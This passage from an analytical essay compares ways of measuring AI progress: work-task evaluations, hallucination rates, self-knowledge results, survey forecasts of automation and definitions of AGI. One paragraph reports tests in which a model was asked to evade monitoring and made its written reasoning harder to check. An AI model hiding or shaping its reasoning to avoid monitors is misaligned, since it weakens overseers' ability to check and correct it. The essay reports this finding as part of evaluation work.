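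Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and an employer with more routine work might have reached a different conclusion.

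The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. Some of the increase came from better software around the models. The success rate has risen more than sixfold, but the best agent still fails on about five projects out of six. By comparison, Fable 5 scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4.

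### Factual reliability and self-knowledge

Models don't always become more reliable as they become more capable. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o3, gave more right answers than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, but also twice as many wrong ones.

| Per 100 PersonQA questions | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 59 |
| Wrong | 16 | 33 |
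| Neither (presumably abstentions) | 37 | 8 |
| **Hallucination rate** | 30% | 80% |
| **Net score** | 31 | 26 |

OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for o1 and 33% for o3, counting wrong answers as a share of all questions. The rate rose however it is counted, and OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. It was therefore the better model for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does less than 12/17, or about 70%, as much harm as a right answer does good.

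The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra involved no such trade-off. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose 4 points. Astra therefore gave at least 40% fewer wrong answers, and it did better than Sol whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Someone who cares mainly about factual reliability would call Astra a major advance, even though its overall score on the Intelligence Index didn't change.

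GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate of 59% comes from the revised version of the test. It can't be compared with Astra's 51%, so the higher figure isn't evidence of a step backwards.

OpenAI's results on self-knowledge are mixed. Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2% (lower is better) on OpenAI's own "hallucination" benchmark, which appears to test what a model claims about its abilities and tools. But OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring. Astra had more control over what it wrote on simple tasks and needed fewer written steps. Astra may therefore describe its abilities more accurately than Sol while giving people less chance to check how it reached an answer.

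### Two wordings of full automation

Definitions affect forecasts as well as measurements. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites two results from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do everything that human workers do. The median forecast for a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For a 50% chance of automating all *labour*, meaning every occupation, the median was 2116.

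These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than the automation of every task, but the researchers predicted it would come 69 years later. Adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be possible, not what employers would choose to do.

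The survey gave the two questions to different people, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Before answering, those asked about labour considered particular occupations, including surgeon and one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't.

Both forecasts are out of date, since the survey came before most of the progress described here. The survey is still a reason to be wary of any headline that gives a single date for AGI, because a change of wording moved the median forecast by more than the length of most people's working lives.

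### Conclusions that don't depend on the measure

Astra did better than Sol at mathematics but worse on some work tasks, so their ranking depends on the weights. The weights don't change the ranking of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The conclusion that models are improving over the long term is also fairly secure. No comparison here spanning more than a year shows models getting worse overall, although the strictest average shows no change between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The measures differ much more on the size of each step and how much progress remains.

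Whether an AI system counts as AGI depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that the models of 2024–2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a human range of abilities or on efficient learning didn't, and economic definitions couldn't be applied because there was too little evidence about jobs. He did the scoring alone, so others might judge some cases differently. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results have since made the case for AGI much stronger under definitions based on efficient learning, but they don't strengthen it under definitions that require hearing or lasting memory.

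| Yardstick | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of ten abilities | GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI | Strong domains make up for a zero in memory |
| Geometric mean of the same abilities | No progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Both have at least one zero |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter | Astra is more efficient than the human baseline | It keeps its reasoning between turns |
| ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up | Astra still has some way to go | It keeps only the notes it chose to write |
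| Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | Astra is no better than Sol | Gains in recall offset losses in office work and other areas |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, September 2026 | Astra is the best model so far | The index gives credit for its gains in mathematics |
| 50% time horizon | Opus 4.5 is ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | It does better on long tasks |
| 80% time horizon | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is slightly ahead | It is more dependable on short tasks |
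| Epoch's standard for employees | No model is ready | Open-ended tasks require judgement |
| Correct answers on PersonQA | o3 is better than o1 | It answers more questions |
| Wrong answers on PersonQA | o3 is worse than o1 | It guesses more often |
| Expert forecasts of full automation | 2047 or 2116 | One question was about tasks, the other about occupations |
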